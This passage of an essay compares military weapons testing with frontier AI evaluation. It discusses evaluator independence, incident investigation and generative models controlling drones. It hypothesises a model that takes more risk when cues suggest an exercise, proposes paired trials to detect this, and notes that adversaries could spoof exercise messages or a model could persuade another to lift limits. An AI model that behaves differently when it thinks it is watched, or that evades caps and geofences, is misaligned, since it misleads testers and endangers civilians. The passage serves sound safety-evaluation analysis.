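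Evaluators in both fields have limited independence. The Pentagon's operational test office evaluates trials but has no vote on fielding. An internal advisory group at OpenAI recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organizations would place assessors inside the company. The arrangement includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which address the risk that assessors will come to share the confidence of the people they assess. Outsiders gain better access to evidence, as operational testers have, but that access does not give them the power to stop a release.

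Both fields need independent investigators to find the cause of an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposals, which include searching training data for similar behavior and retraining a model without parts of that data to see what changes. Retraining a frontier model would be very expensive, but retraining a small target recognition network should cost much less, so weapons developers may be better able to follow the advice than the AI companies it was meant for.

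### Generative models inside weapons

A weapon controlled by a generative model would have both problems. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, reviewers flagged the industry's turn toward military use as an emerging risk. The White House wants the military to get quick access to the most advanced commercial models, but the Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI excludes generative models.

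If a language model assigns targets to ten drones and receives its orders as text, the orders on a test range might contain the name of an exercise, coordinates in a well-known test area or a reminder about the safety monitor. Unlike a conventional target recognition program, the language model would process these words, and its training data may have included a good deal about military exercises.

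Testers could run the same simulated mission 1,000 times with the exercise heading and 1,000 times without it. If the model approved an attack on a doubtful target in 2% of the runs with the heading and 5% of those without, the difference would almost never be due to chance, and it would mean that range trials understate the risk. If the rates were equal, the testers could rule out a large effect from the heading, but not from other clues that the mission is an exercise. They would also have to test whether the model takes more risks when it classifies targets as simulated. That classification could be correct on the range, where US jets have fired real missiles at digital targets, but the same classification could be disastrous in combat.

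An enemy could exploit either tendency by sending false messages that an exercise was under way, which could make the model hold back from a real attack or fire at something it would otherwise have left alone. A separate geofence or a cap on shots would still work if the model couldn't change the limits or persuade another model to lift them. But neither would stop the drones from attacking a bus inside the geofence with their first shot.
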